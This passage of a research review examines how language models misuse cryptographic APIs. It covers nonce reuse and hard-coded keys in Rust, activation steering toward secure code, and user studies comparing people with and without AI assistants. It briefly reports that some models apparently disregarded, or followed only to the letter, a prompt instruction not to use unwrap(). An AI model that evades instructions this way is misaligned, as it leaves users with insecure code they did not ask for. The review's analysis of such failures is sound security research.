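The last column is there because all 20 of DeepSeek Coder's AES programs for the first two prompts compiled, and none of its other 60 programs did. Elsayed and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model's ten answers to a prompt can be almost identical. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of 24 different programs than of 240, and the reported p-value of 0.002 for the effect of the prompt overstates the certainty.

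Chain-of-thought prompts did worst overall, but when DeepSeek Coder is excluded, they tie with the constraint-based prompts, and the security-focused prompt does best. The security-focused prompt named real functions for creating keys and nonces, which probably made the code more likely to compile as well as more secure.

In 82% of the chain-of-thought failures, the program called a function that did not exist. Elsayed and colleagues think the models stated the right principle, such as using a new nonce each time, and then made up a plausible call to carry it out. Some of these calls may have come from another version of the library. The study gives `Nonce::generate()` as an example of an invented call, but RustCrypto's newer *Crate aes_gcm* documentation uses it. The study's other example, `generate_nonce()`, exists even in the requested version as a cipher method, if the program imports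 `AeadCore`.

Asking for reasoning first isn't always harmful. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompts and self-correction reduced vulnerabilities in Python. The three models in the Rust study are old and could not run the compiler, so their low compilation rate is weak evidence about today's coding agents. The mistakes in the programs that did compile are more relevant, because running the compiler would not have revealed them.

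### What the Rust checker flagged

No suitable tool existed for Rust, so Elsayed and colleagues wrote a checker with nine rules. It flagged 32 of the 56 compiled programs (57%).

| Problem | Programs |
|---|---|
| `unwrap()` or `expect()` on a cryptographic operation | 32 |
| The same nonce in two encryptions | 1 |
| Hard-coded key | 1 |
| Weak random numbers or outdated calls | 0 |

Encryption and decryption in these libraries return either a result or an error. Calling `unwrap()` extracts the result but stops the program if there is an error, and `expect()` does the same with a message. If a server decrypts this way, anyone who can send it an altered message may be able to crash it, but the server doesn't reveal the plaintext or accept the altered message. The crash is a reliability problem that attackers can exploit, and arguably not a cryptographic misuse. If only nonce and key errors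 are counted, the rate falls from 57% to 3.6%.

All 20 of DeepSeek Coder's compiled programs avoided `unwrap()` and `expect()`, so the 32 flagged programs were among the 36 from the other two models, and only four of those 36 avoided both calls. The security-focused prompt said not to use `unwrap()` on cryptographic operations. None of the 17 programs that compiled under this prompt came from DeepSeek Coder, so at least 13 of them used `unwrap()` or `expect()`. The models may have disregarded the instruction, or they may have followed it literally and used `expect()`, which the prompt did not mention.

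The true number of key and nonce errors could be somewhat higher than two, because the checker can miss misuses. When the researchers tested it on 18 known misuses that they had translated from Java, it found 14. It missed some fixed keys and IVs that reached the cipher indirectly, for instance through a string that the program later converted to bytes.

CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose analyser, did not find either of the two errors. It gave two warnings, both about one program and both wrong. The program contained these lines:

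```rust
let mut nonce = [0u8; 12];
OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut nonce);
```

The first line creates twelve zeros and the second replaces them with random bytes. CodeQL reported a hard-coded value because it did not account for the second line. This is a poor result, but two real errors are too few to measure CodeQL's detection rate with any precision. CodeQL also had no rule written for this experiment, unlike the researchers' checker.

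### Why the compiler accepts a repeated nonce

The program that reused a nonce came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In simplified form, it did this:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, plaintext);

// later, with the same key
let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, Payload { msg: plaintext, aad: extra });
```

The code uses the same random nonce twice, a mistake that a check of the nonce's source would miss. The chain-of-thought prompt had asked the model about the most critical security requirement and the secure generation of nonces just before it wrote the code.

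As with GCM, the reuse would reveal the XOR of two different messages, but this program encrypts the same message both times, so the main damage is to authentication. The second call adds associated data, which the tag protects but the cipher doesn't encrypt. Leaving out the modular arithmetic, a Poly1305 tag is

t = f(r) + s

The secret numbers r and s depend on the key and the nonce, and f is a polynomial that anyone can construct from the ciphertext and associated data. If two tags share a nonce, subtracting them cancels s:

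t₁ − t₂ = f₁(r) − f₂(r)

An attacker who sees both messages knows everything in this equation except r. Solving it leaves a few candidates for r, and with the right one the attacker can forge messages under that nonce. In GCM, the equivalent of r depends only on the key, so one repeated nonce can let the attacker forge messages under other nonces too.

GCM nonce reuse also occurs in production systems. *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, by Böck, Zauner and colleagues, reports an internet scan that found 184 HTTPS servers repeating nonces, some of them belonging to financial institutions.

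Rust's compiler can't reject this program, although it is known for rejecting unsafe ones. In RustCrypto's *aes-gcm 0.10.3*, the AES library version that the prompts requested, a nonce is an ordinary array of bytes. The compiler checks its length, but the `&` in the call means that the cipher only borrows the array, so the program can use it again.

A library can do better by taking ownership of the nonce when a program encrypts with it. Rust lets a program hand over a value only once, unless the value's type permits copying. The library ring uses this rule. According to its documentation on docs.rs, it deliberately prevents nonces from being cloned so that a program uses each one at most once. If Gemini's program had tried to pass the same ring nonce to two encryptions, it would not have compiled.

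But the programmer creates a ring nonce from bytes, and can copy those:

```rust
let a = Nonce::assume_unique_for_key(bytes);
let b = Nonce::assume_unique_for_key(bytes);
```

These are two separate objects with the same contents, and the compiler accepts both. No compiler can fully solve the problem, because a nonce must be unique among all the messages ever encrypted with the key. A program that resets its counter to zero on every restart may use each nonce once per run and still repeat all of them in the next run.

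### The mistakes that remain without ECB

An insecure default can explain some uses of ECB in Java, but not in Python. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* identified 13 definite uses of ECB in human-written projects, and in every case the code named the mode explicitly. Removing an insecure default isn't enough if developers or models can still select the insecure option.

Removing insecure options from the library works better. The Python library PyNaCl allows neither ECB nor a badly chosen IV, and the survey found only two misuses of it, both constant keys. Another library, `cryptography`, still includes the dangerous options alongside a simpler, recommended class called Fernet. Its users rarely got the mode or the IV wrong, and most of their misuses were constant keys. In CIPHER, hard-coded keys were the second most common flaw among those listed, with 1,459 findings.

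An interface can't easily prevent hard-coded keys, because it can't distinguish 32 secret bytes from 32 bytes typed into the source code. It can offer a function that generates a key, as the Rust libraries do, but a program that decrypts existing data must be able to supply the old key.

A library that looks safer can be harder to use. In *How Usable are Rust Cryptography APIs?*, Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018) gave 28 students tasks with either the ring or rust-crypto library. The students were more successful with rust-crypto, although Mindermann and colleagues had expected ring to be more usable. The researchers' recommendations included carefully chosen example code.

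The hard-coded key in the Rust experiment shows why the examples matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote:

```rust
Key::from_slice(b"an example very very secret key.")
```

The same 32 characters appear in an older version of docs.rs' *Crate chacha20poly1305*, the library's official documentation, and in the matching page for AES, docs.rs' *Crate aes_gcm*. A model is very unlikely to produce "very very" by chance, so it almost certainly learned the key from this example or from code that had copied it. The library's documentation comes from comments in its source code, so training data from public repositories could have included the example. This is much clearer evidence of reproduction than a line such as `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, but it is one program out of 56.

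The models may have learned other practices from the old example. It calls `expect()` after both encryption and decryption, next to a comment that the reader should handle the error instead. It also sets the nonce to the text "unique nonce", with a comment that it must be different for each message. Anyone who copies the line into a function and calls the function twice will reuse the nonce.

RustCrypto has since replaced the example. The new one, in the documentation for version 0.10 (docs.rs, *Crate chacha20poly1305*), generates both the key and the nonce at random and returns errors to the caller. The prompt asked Gemini for version 0.10, but Gemini's code still used the key from the old page.

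## How models represent secure and insecure choices internally

A model that writes ECB or a constant IV may not internally distinguish that choice from the secure one, or it may distinguish them and still write the insecure one. Reading the finished program doesn't reveal which, so Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, examined the internal activity of five open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They found that their method, CrypSteer, which makes a single adjustment per model, increased the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points without changing the prompt or training the model further.

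### Pairs of programs that differ in one choice

The material is 48,000 pairs of short programs, divided equally among Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. Both programs in a pair do the same job, but one makes a secure choice and the other a misuse:

```python
digest = hashes.Hash(hashes.SHA256())   # secure
digest = hashes.Hash(hashes.SHA1())     # misuse
```

The pairs cover ten misuses, adapted from the list in the GPT-4 study. Some replace CBC mode with ECB, a random IV with a constant one, or a 2048-bit RSA key with a 1024-bit one. Others cut the iteration count from 100,000 to 100 or move a password from the program's environment into its source code.

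Five GPT models wrote 12,000 original programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol turned each into four matched pairs with different layouts. For example, one layout stores the key in a variable and another passes it directly to the cipher. "Secure" refers only to the choice that differs within a pair, so a program that uses CBC without an authentication tag can count as secure, although the CIPHER study would have flagged it.

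### Repair vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Lu and colleagues ran every program through each model and averaged the activations at one middle layer over the whole program except its import lines. Subtracting one average from the other gives the repair vector:

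δ = h̄(secure program) − h̄(misuse program)

Because the two programs are otherwise the same, δ describes how the model's internal state changes when somebody corrects one mistake.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity was between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the model, for the same misuse in different languages, but only 0.10 to 0.13 for different misuses in the same language. Correcting ECB in Java therefore changes a model's state in much the same way as correcting ECB in Python, and quite differently from lengthening an RSA key in Java.

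Shared wording could explain part of this. The correction for SHA-1 is SHA-256 in all four languages, 1024 always becomes 2048, and the averages include the edited words. The vectors for hash functions and message authentication codes also resemble each other, possibly because both corrections replace the name of a weak hash function. The similarities show that the models represent each correction consistently, but a model might do that without representing security.

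### Combining ten corrections into one direction

Some repair vectors were 14 to 22 times as long as others, so Lu and colleagues first scaled them all to the same length. They then searched for the line through the origin closest to all the vectors by choosing the direction v that maximises the average of (u · v)² over the scaled vectors u. They took the ten best candidates and picked the one that pointed toward the secure side for the most misuses.

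The researchers checked the result by recomputing the direction without 30% of the original programs. Between 89% and 98% of the omitted repairs pointed at least slightly in the recomputed direction. Ten unrelated corrections could produce much the same result, so this isn't strong evidence of a general distinction between secure and insecure code. The average of ten perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them. The omitted repairs had an average cosine of 0.32 to 0.34 with the recomputed direction.

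### Steering the models while they write

Activation steering means adding a direction to the activations during generation. For every token the model writes, CrypSteer makes this change at the chosen layer:

h′ₜ = hₜ + ασv

Here hₜ is the token's activation and v is the shared direction, with length 1. The number σ measures how widely activations vary between programs in that model, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model toward the misuses.

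Each model wrote 6,000 programs per setting, 30 for each of 200 prompts. An automatic checker counted a program as secure if it used the relevant call and every such use was secure. It counted a program as valid if it compiled or parsed and contained a complete, connected series of cryptographic calls. Nobody ran the programs to see whether they worked. Lu reviewed 600 outputs by hand and agreed with the checker's security labels in 97% of cases.

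| Model | Secure, unsteered | Secure, steered (α = 1) | Secure, reversed (α = −1) | Secure and valid, unsteered | Secure and valid, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 33.2% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 36.2% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.4% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 61.9% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

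Steering increased the share of secure programs by between 5.28 points (Qwen2.5-Coder) and 15.00 points (Llama). The share of programs that were both secure and valid rose less, by 2.32 to 9.67 points, partly because steering made four of the models slightly worse at writing valid code. Qwen2.5-Coder's 2.32-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Doubling the steering strength reduced the share of secure and valid programs in four models.

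Reversing the direction lowered the secure rate by 11 to 29 percentage points. If steering merely disrupted the models, it would probably have lowered the rate both ways, so this is good evidence that the direction affects the choice between secure and insecure code. Reverse steering also broke many of Llama's programs, but the secure share fell even among the valid ones, from 65% without steering to 34%. Forward steering raised it to 82%.

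Lu and colleagues also recomputed the direction for each test, leaving out the misuse being tested. The gains were still 3.9 to 13.2 points. This suggests that the ten corrections have something in common, since a direction built from nine of them helped with the tenth.

The misuses may have something fairly simple in common, however. For keys, IVs, salts and passwords, the secure program replaces a hardcoded value with one from a random generator or from outside the program. A direction computed without the IV pairs can still capture this difference from the keys and salts. ECB and short RSA keys are less similar to the other misuses among the ten, so they would be a harder test, but the published gains for this experiment are averages over all the misuses. The direction might also separate finished code from example code, in which case it would make the programs safer without representing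 security itself.

### Which choices were most often secure

The appendix breaks the results down by misuse, with 600 programs per model for each. The last two columns average the five models.

| Misuse tested | Llama | CodeGemma | Qwen | Qwen-Coder | DeepSeek | Average secure | Average secure, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded password | 37% | 25% | 14% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 34% |
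| Predictable key | 55% | 18% | 29% | 54% | 46% | 40% | 50% |
| Predictable salt | 61% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 69% | 53% | 65% |
| Constant or predictable IV in CBC mode | 68% | 29% | 47% | 68% | 55% | 53% | 60% |
| Too few iterations | 65% | 44% | 45% | 56% | 80% | 58% | 72% |
| Ordinary random number generator | 58% | 62% | 59% | 64% | 69% | 62% | 65% |
| ECB mode | 73% | 72% | 64% | 56% | 47% | 62% | 71% |
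| Short RSA key | 64% | 53% | 79% | 78% | 62% | 67% | 81% |
| Weak message authentication code | 67% | 55% | 94% | 96% | 77% | 78% | 87% |
| Broken hash function | 74% | 76% | 82% | 94% | 89% | 83% | 93% |

Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give misuse rates, because a program doesn't count as secure if it contains both a secure and an insecure call or if the checker can't determine its security. This probably matters most for CodeGemma, because only 38% of its programs were valid. The figures also can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 36.6% misuse rate, because the checker looked for only one misuse in each program. For example, a program with a random IV and a hard-coded key passes the IV test.

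Even so, the order is familiar, with the four lowest averages all involving values that a program should generate or obtain but that models tend to hard-code. The models chose algorithms more reliably, though ECB remained a problem. DeepSeek, the largest of the five, did worst on ECB, with 47% of its programs secure. It still did much better than GPT-4, which nearly always used ECB unless the prompt asked for CBC.

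The programming language made little difference on average. The secure rate was 56% in Python, 57% in Java, 59% in TypeScript and 61% in C#. The rate varied more between models. In Python, it was 70% for Llama and 32% for CodeGemma. The appendix doesn't break down the unsteered rates by both misuse and language, so it is unclear whether ECB was more common in Java, where it is the default.

Steering raised the secure rate in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and misuse. The exceptions were DeepSeek's use of salts and Qwen's use of message authentication codes. Hard-coded passwords became less frequent but were still common.

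For random number generators, a direction computed only from their pairs unexpectedly lowered the secure rate in all five models, while the shared direction raised it. A vector that separates secure programs from insecure ones evidently does not always make a model write secure code.

### Distinctions that models have but don't use

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, found a similar mismatch in the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell safe Python code from vulnerable code. Then they switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate classifiers, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe version changed. A head's rank by classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with the size of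 that change.

One of their five weaknesses was faulty certificate checking. The classifier detected it with at least 65% accuracy in 960 of the model's 1,024 heads. But their main steering method did not reduce the flaw, which appeared in three of 51 programs before steering and four afterward. With so few faulty programs, this is weak evidence about steering, but it does show why a classifier's success doesn't establish that the model uses what the classifier detects. For the same reason, CrypSteer's steering results are more convincing than its cosines.

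Researchers disagree about whether models can report the flaws they represent internally. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* that several versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama did about as well as guessing when asked whether code was vulnerable, while classifiers trained on the models' activations did better. Sandoval (2026) reports in *The Format-Reliability Gap* that a model which has just written a vulnerability will often name it when asked. That fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the newer coding agents they tested attributed 76.5% of their vulnerable choices to following the existing code. The results may differ because each group tested different models and flaws.

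Sandoval also places the failure in the model's final layer, arguing that pressure to produce fluent, well-formed output overrides the security signal there. The evidence from Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, is hard to reconcile with this account. In their multiple-choice test, steering Llama 3.1 8B worked best around layers 13 to 15 of 32 and had little effect in the late layers. They did find that activations could point away from security while a model processed insecure code, such as a password function that used MD5, and they describe models as often "aware" of the flaws they write.

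Lu and colleagues built directions with both Sandoval's and Wendlinger's methods and tested them on the same prompts. Both methods raised the secure rate in every model, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. CrypSteer's direction raised it more, but all three methods used the layer and strength chosen for CrypSteer, so the comparison may be unfair to the other two.

Models may also represent the relative safety of two programs more accurately than whether a single program is safe. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight models using C code from before and after security fixes. Along a single direction in the models' internal representations, the vulnerable version lay on the expected side of its corrected counterpart in 87% to 88% of pairs. Classifying programs one at a time was much harder, with a best score of about 0.65,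 compared with 0.5 for guessing. This would make it difficult for a model to judge a single program, but it might matter less during generation, when the model chooses between continuations such as `CBC` and `ECB`.

On the same scale, CrypSteer's classifiers scored 0.78 to 0.82 on types of misuse or programming languages absent from their training. Each score averages the two kinds of test, so if the classifiers scored nearly perfectly on new languages, they could have scored below 0.65 on new types of misuse in all five models.

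### Where the distinction came from

CrypSteer's results make it unlikely that these five models misuse cryptographic APIs simply because they lack a representation of the secure alternative. Steering weak enough not to break most programs still changed many of the models' choices. However, the researchers set the steering direction using labels they supplied, so the models did not have to identify the secure option themselves.

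The experiment also doesn't show where the models learned the distinction. It could have come from secure and insecure code on GitHub, from documentation that warns against ECB, or from later fine-tuning. All five models had received instruction training. Repeating the analysis on versions from before that training would show whether the distinction was already there, but tracing it to public repositories would still require changing the training data.

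It is also unknown whether much larger models have a similar shared direction. Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-5.5 or other closed models, so they can only study behaviour. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models and coding agents on 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules and found that the systems understood the rules better than they applied them when writing code. GPT-5.5's success with a list of misuses in the prompt fits that pattern, but it doesn't show that the model had already made the same distinctions internally.

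## Model and human answers compared directly

Neither models nor people have consistently done better when given the same cryptographic tasks. ChatGPT's Java answers had fewer weak algorithms than answers on Stack Overflow but more hard-coded credentials. In 2022, programmers with an AI assistant wrote worse encryption code than those without one, but in a 2026 study, developers who used Google's Gemini stored passwords more safely than those who worked alone. These comparisons avoid the main problem with comparing GPT-4's 62% to GitHub's 64%, which is that the tasks differed. The results still depend heavily on who the people were and what the prompt contained.

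### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow answers

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, took security-related Java answers posted on Stack Overflow between 2008 and 2017 from an existing collection. They sent the full text of each question to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, and asked for code that would compile. They kept only snippets that compiled, which left 108 pairs of human and model snippets from 87 questions, and checked both snippets in each pair with CodeQL.

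CodeQL reported 248 weaknesses in ChatGPT's code, 18% fewer than the 302 in the human code (the paper rounds this up to 20%). One sentence in the paper's conclusion reverses this result, contradicting the data and the rest of the text.

CodeQL found fewer weaknesses in total in ChatGPT's snippets than in the human ones, but slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one (87, or 81%, compared with 83, or 77%). The difference in the number of snippets could easily be due to chance. The difference in total weaknesses was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that test treats every finding as independent, and a single Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25).

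Many of the findings concern ordinary bugs, such as files that the program never closes. These are the main ones related to cryptography:

| Weakness | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm or hash function | 95 | 122 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 36 | 20 |
| Badly seeded random number generator | 0 | 16 |
| Faulty certificate check | 13 | 12 |
| Predictable IV | 7 | 8 |
| Inadequate encryption strength | 4 | 7 |
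| RSA with weak padding | 3 | 6 |

The paper describes these figures as numbers of snippets, but 122 is more than the 108 snippets on each side, so they must be numbers of individual findings. The 16 seeding errors are less serious than they sound. They come from a rule against creating a random number generator and using it only once, a practice that matters little if the number has no security purpose.

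ChatGPT's lead on algorithms may be partly due to the age of the human answers. The newest were from 2017, the year researchers published the first SHA-1 collision, while the GPT-3.5 version tested dates from 2023. A person answering the same questions in 2023 might also have avoided SHA-1. The request for compilable code, on the other hand, may have hurt ChatGPT's results, since a model that has to produce a complete program often makes up a password, as GPT-4 did.

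ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers to the same question seldom contained the same mistake. Only 67 of 274 distinct weaknesses (about 25%) appeared in both snippets of a pair, so ChatGPT was not simply repeating the Stack Overflow answer. The question still strongly affected whether the code had weaknesses. The overlap figures imply that both snippets were free of weaknesses in 13 pairs, whereas about five would be expected if ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to the human ones.

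Hamer and colleagues ask why there was any difference, given that ChatGPT had learned from sites such as Stack Overflow, and suggest that combining many sources may remove some mistakes. This is plausible for rare mistakes, but a model that favours the most common code, as DeepAPI's ranking did, would repeat common mistakes more often than people do. Hard-coded credentials could be one such common mistake.

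### Questions that already contain the mistake

*Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2024) examines what happens when programmers ask for help with broken code that is also insecure. Firouzi and Ghafari collected 3,426 Stack Overflow posts about symmetric encryption with the JCA and manually checked the question and accepted answer in 400 of them against 13 rules.

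Of the posts, 327 (82%) broke at least one rule. The most common violations were CBC mode (164 posts), ECB mode (127), fixed keys (100) and fixed IVs (48).

Most violations were already in the question, and the accepted answer rarely dealt with them. Of the 86 accepted answers to posts with ECB mode, only seven warned about the mode or replaced it. Of the 73 accepted answers to posts with fixed keys, six warned about the key or replaced it. People raised or hinted at security in only 109 of the 400 posts.

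Firouzi and Ghafari then gave GPT-3.5 100 of these questions. They chose only posts that had an accepted answer and at least one violation, so the human side had a failure rate of 100% by design. The experiment therefore can't show whether ChatGPT is safer than Stack Overflow. It shows which mistakes ChatGPT corrects, and how much prompting that takes:

| Prompt | Answers without a violation, out of 100 |
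|---|---|
| The question as posted | 3 |
| The question, with a request for a secure solution | 42 |
| A further question about each line that was still faulty | 68 |

When given the question as posted, ChatGPT repeated nearly every violation in its answer. It corrected five and added four new ones. The repeated violations were already in the prompt, so they are not evidence that the model learned them from public code. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in coding agents, which copied insecure code from the projects they were working on.

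Asking ChatGPT for a secure solution fixed its answers to 42 questions, and in nearly every case ChatGPT then identified DES and ECB as insecure. Pointing to the faulty line fixed another 26. This second method has limited practical use, since a developer who can point to the faulty line already knows most of what the model would add. Telling ChatGPT to make sure every line was secure did not work as a substitute.

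Even a detailed prompt left gaps. In one case the researchers asked for a secure algorithm, mode and IV, and for no hard-coded secrets. ChatGPT chose GCM with a random nonce, but it kept a hard-coded password and a fixed salt, and derived the key like this:

key = first 16 bytes of SHA-256(salt + username + password)

Besides relying on a single fast hash, the formula joins the username and password without a separator. The user "user1" with password "password" gets the same key as "user" with password "1password", because both produce "user1password". When the researchers asked about the line with the salt, ChatGPT correctly explained why a fixed salt is bad and generated a random one.

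Of the 32 final answers that still had a violation, 30 used CBC and two used a weak key derivation function. Firouzi and Ghafari counted every use of CBC as a violation, even though they consider it secure outside client-server programs, because a short snippet rarely shows where the code will run. Without that rule, 98 of the 100 final answers would pass. The share of human posts with a violation also falls, from 82% to 45%, when CBC and constants that looked like demonstration placeholders are excluded.

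Some of the CBC answers were still bad advice. One question was about a chat application, where an attacker could send altered messages. ChatGPT first recommended GCM, but it recommended CBC when the researchers asked again later.

### Encryption and signing with an AI assistant

Developers can edit or reject what a model writes, so the security of the finished program also depends on them. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five short security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 participants to have access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web, so the control group represents programmers who can use Google and Stack Overflow.

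Two of the tasks were cryptographic, both in Python. One was to encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key. The other was to sign a message with a given key for ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | With assistant (33) | Without (14) |
|---|---|---|
| **Encryption:** secure | 7 | 6 |
| partially secure | 5 | 4 |
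| insecure | 17 | 2 |
| unclear or not working | 4 | 2 |
| **Signing:** secure | 1 | 3 |
| partially secure | 20 | 9 |
| insecure | 0 | 0 |
| unclear or not working | 12 | 2 |

On the encryption task, about half of the people with the assistant submitted an insecure solution, compared with one in seven of those without it. A solution counted as insecure if it used a trivial cipher or an unsafe mode or library. The assisted group was significantly more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with another. Codex may have learned these from programming exercises, where they are common.

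An answer that omitted the authentication tag counted as only partially secure. One participant received code that used AES in EAX mode, which produces a tag, as GCM does. The code returned the ciphertext without the tag, and the participant assumed the tag wasn't needed.

In the signing task, the usual fault was a poor source of random numbers. ECDSA needs a new secret number k for every signature. With z computed from the message, d as the private key and r as a published part of the signature, the other published part is

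s = (z + r·d) / k

where the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange this to d = (s·k − z) / r and obtain the private key. Some of the participants with secure solutions used a variant that computes k from the key and the message, so that it needs no random numbers. According to Perry and colleagues, the assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure.

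The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests in reporting "significantly less secure code" from the assisted group. A simple comparison of insecure encryption solutions gives p = 0.017. In a model that accounts for programming experience, student status and security courses, the assistant's effect on encryption had a p-value of 0.018, above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they were testing five tasks. The p-value was 0.166 for signing and 0.056 for all tasks together. The assistant probably did make encryption solutions less secure, but the signing result is based on one secure solution in one group and three in the other.

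On all five tasks, people with the assistant also rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, the average self-rating for security was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. But only two people in the control group wrote insecure encryption code, so this comparison means little, and the pattern across all five tasks is better evidence.

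The tool's settings may have contributed to the poor results. Its default temperature was zero, at which a model always picks the most likely token. Among participants who changed the temperature, 20% of encryption answers were insecure, compared with 70% among those who didn't. A higher temperature lets less common and sometimes better solutions appear. But it is equally possible, as Perry and colleagues note, that people who experiment with settings are more careful programmers.

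### User studies that found little difference

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) report the best-known contrary result in *Lost at C*, but their study involved no cryptography. They asked 58 people, nearly all students, to write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with a Codex assistant, and looked mainly for memory errors. The assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line of code was at most 10% higher than the control group's, according to a test designed to rule out larger increases.

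That result also depends on whether flaws are counted per line or per function. In functions that passed the basic tests, the assisted group had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line, but slightly more per function (2.24 compared with 2.14). The assisted group wrote more lines, which lowers the rate per line even if the number of flaws stays the same.

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) tested 25 people on two C tasks, with and without GitHub Copilot. It found no major difference in security on the easier task and somewhat better security with Copilot on the harder one. One task was a sign-in function, but the published conclusions don't address cryptography separately.

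For Java's security libraries, there is now a study with professionals. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 developers. Each did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without any AI. One of the tasks was to open an encrypted connection with the JSSE, which gives 22 solutions on each side:

| Misuse | Without Copilot (22) | With Copilot (22) |
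|---|---|---|
| Server's name not checked | 22 | 22 |
| Old or unspecified version of the encryption protocol | 19 | 18 |
| Any certificate accepted | 2 | 1 |

The protocol count is strict, because current versions of Java disable the oldest protocols by default even if the program doesn't specify a protocol. The missing hostname check is a real weakness, and people and the model failed equally on it. In the same group's earlier GPT-4 test, none of the 76 programs for encrypted connections checked the hostname.

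This is the closest match between people and models in any of these studies, but it doesn't show that models learned the omission from people. Java checks names only when the programmer requests it, and the connection works without that check. Java checks certificates by default, and only three of the 44 developers broke that check. We would expect both results from the interface's design. Because the misuse rate was 100% for both people and models, the study also could not have detected an assistant that made developers worse at checking names.

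Participants spent an average of 14 minutes on this task with Copilot, compared with 26 without it. Although everyone knew that the researchers would assess security, only two of the 44 deliberately raised it in their prompts. After the sessions, the researchers added one request to the saved conversations: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 protocol faults and 42% of the missing name checks.

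### Where an assistant seems to have helped

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, provide the best evidence that a model can make a cryptographic mistake less common in people's code. They hired 159 developers through a freelancing website to write part of a Python web application with user accounts. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers told every developer to pay attention to security.

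The researchers checked the working solutions for five weaknesses, including insecure password storage. To pass the password check, a program had to use a salt and a suitable password hash such as bcrypt, which is deliberately slow.

| Group | Working solutions | Insecure password storage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 | 40.4% |
| Free Gemini | 41 | 17.1% |
| Paid Gemini | 50 | 20.0% |

Overall security did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.077), mainly because Gemini made almost no difference to three of the other four weaknesses. For passwords alone, 19 of 47 developers without AI failed, compared with 17 of 91 with it. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is fairly strong evidence, but singling out the largest of five differences exaggerates it.

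The participants' comments suggest that Gemini did not always offer a secure solution without being asked. One developer, who already knew about password storage, reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text. Others said Gemini had helped them choose a hashing method. Some of the improvement may therefore come from developers who knew that passwords need hashing and used the model to find out how.

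This result can be reconciled with that of Perry and colleagues. Codex was an early text-completion model without the human-feedback training that chatbots like Gemini receive. Password hashing in a web application is also a common task with a short, well-known solution, whereas secure encryption requires several correct choices in a row. Most participants in the later study were working developers who could judge the model's output, though Jost and colleagues found that those who reported security experience did no better than the rest.

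### AI-written and human-written code in repositories

Comparisons of code that developers have published avoid artificial tasks. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched AI-generated code with human-written code and ran CodeQL on both. The AI-generated code had 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines and the human code had 13.56, but the rates of high-risk alerts were similar. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), however, found that severe vulnerabilities were more common in the AI-generated code.

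In the 2026 comparison, human-written code contained more hard-coded secrets, such as API keys and tokens, than model-written code. Hamer and colleagues found the opposite for ChatGPT. The results may differ because the secrets are of different kinds. A person working on a real project has real keys to paste in, while a model answering a question has to invent one, and a scanner that looks for real keys may ignore an invented one such as `ThisIsASecretKey`.

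Timing leaks also made up a larger share of the alerts in human-written code than in model-generated code. A typical example is a program that compares a message's authentication code with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. The comparison takes slightly longer when more of the initial bytes are correct, so an attacker who can measure the time may be able to guess the authentication code one byte at a time.

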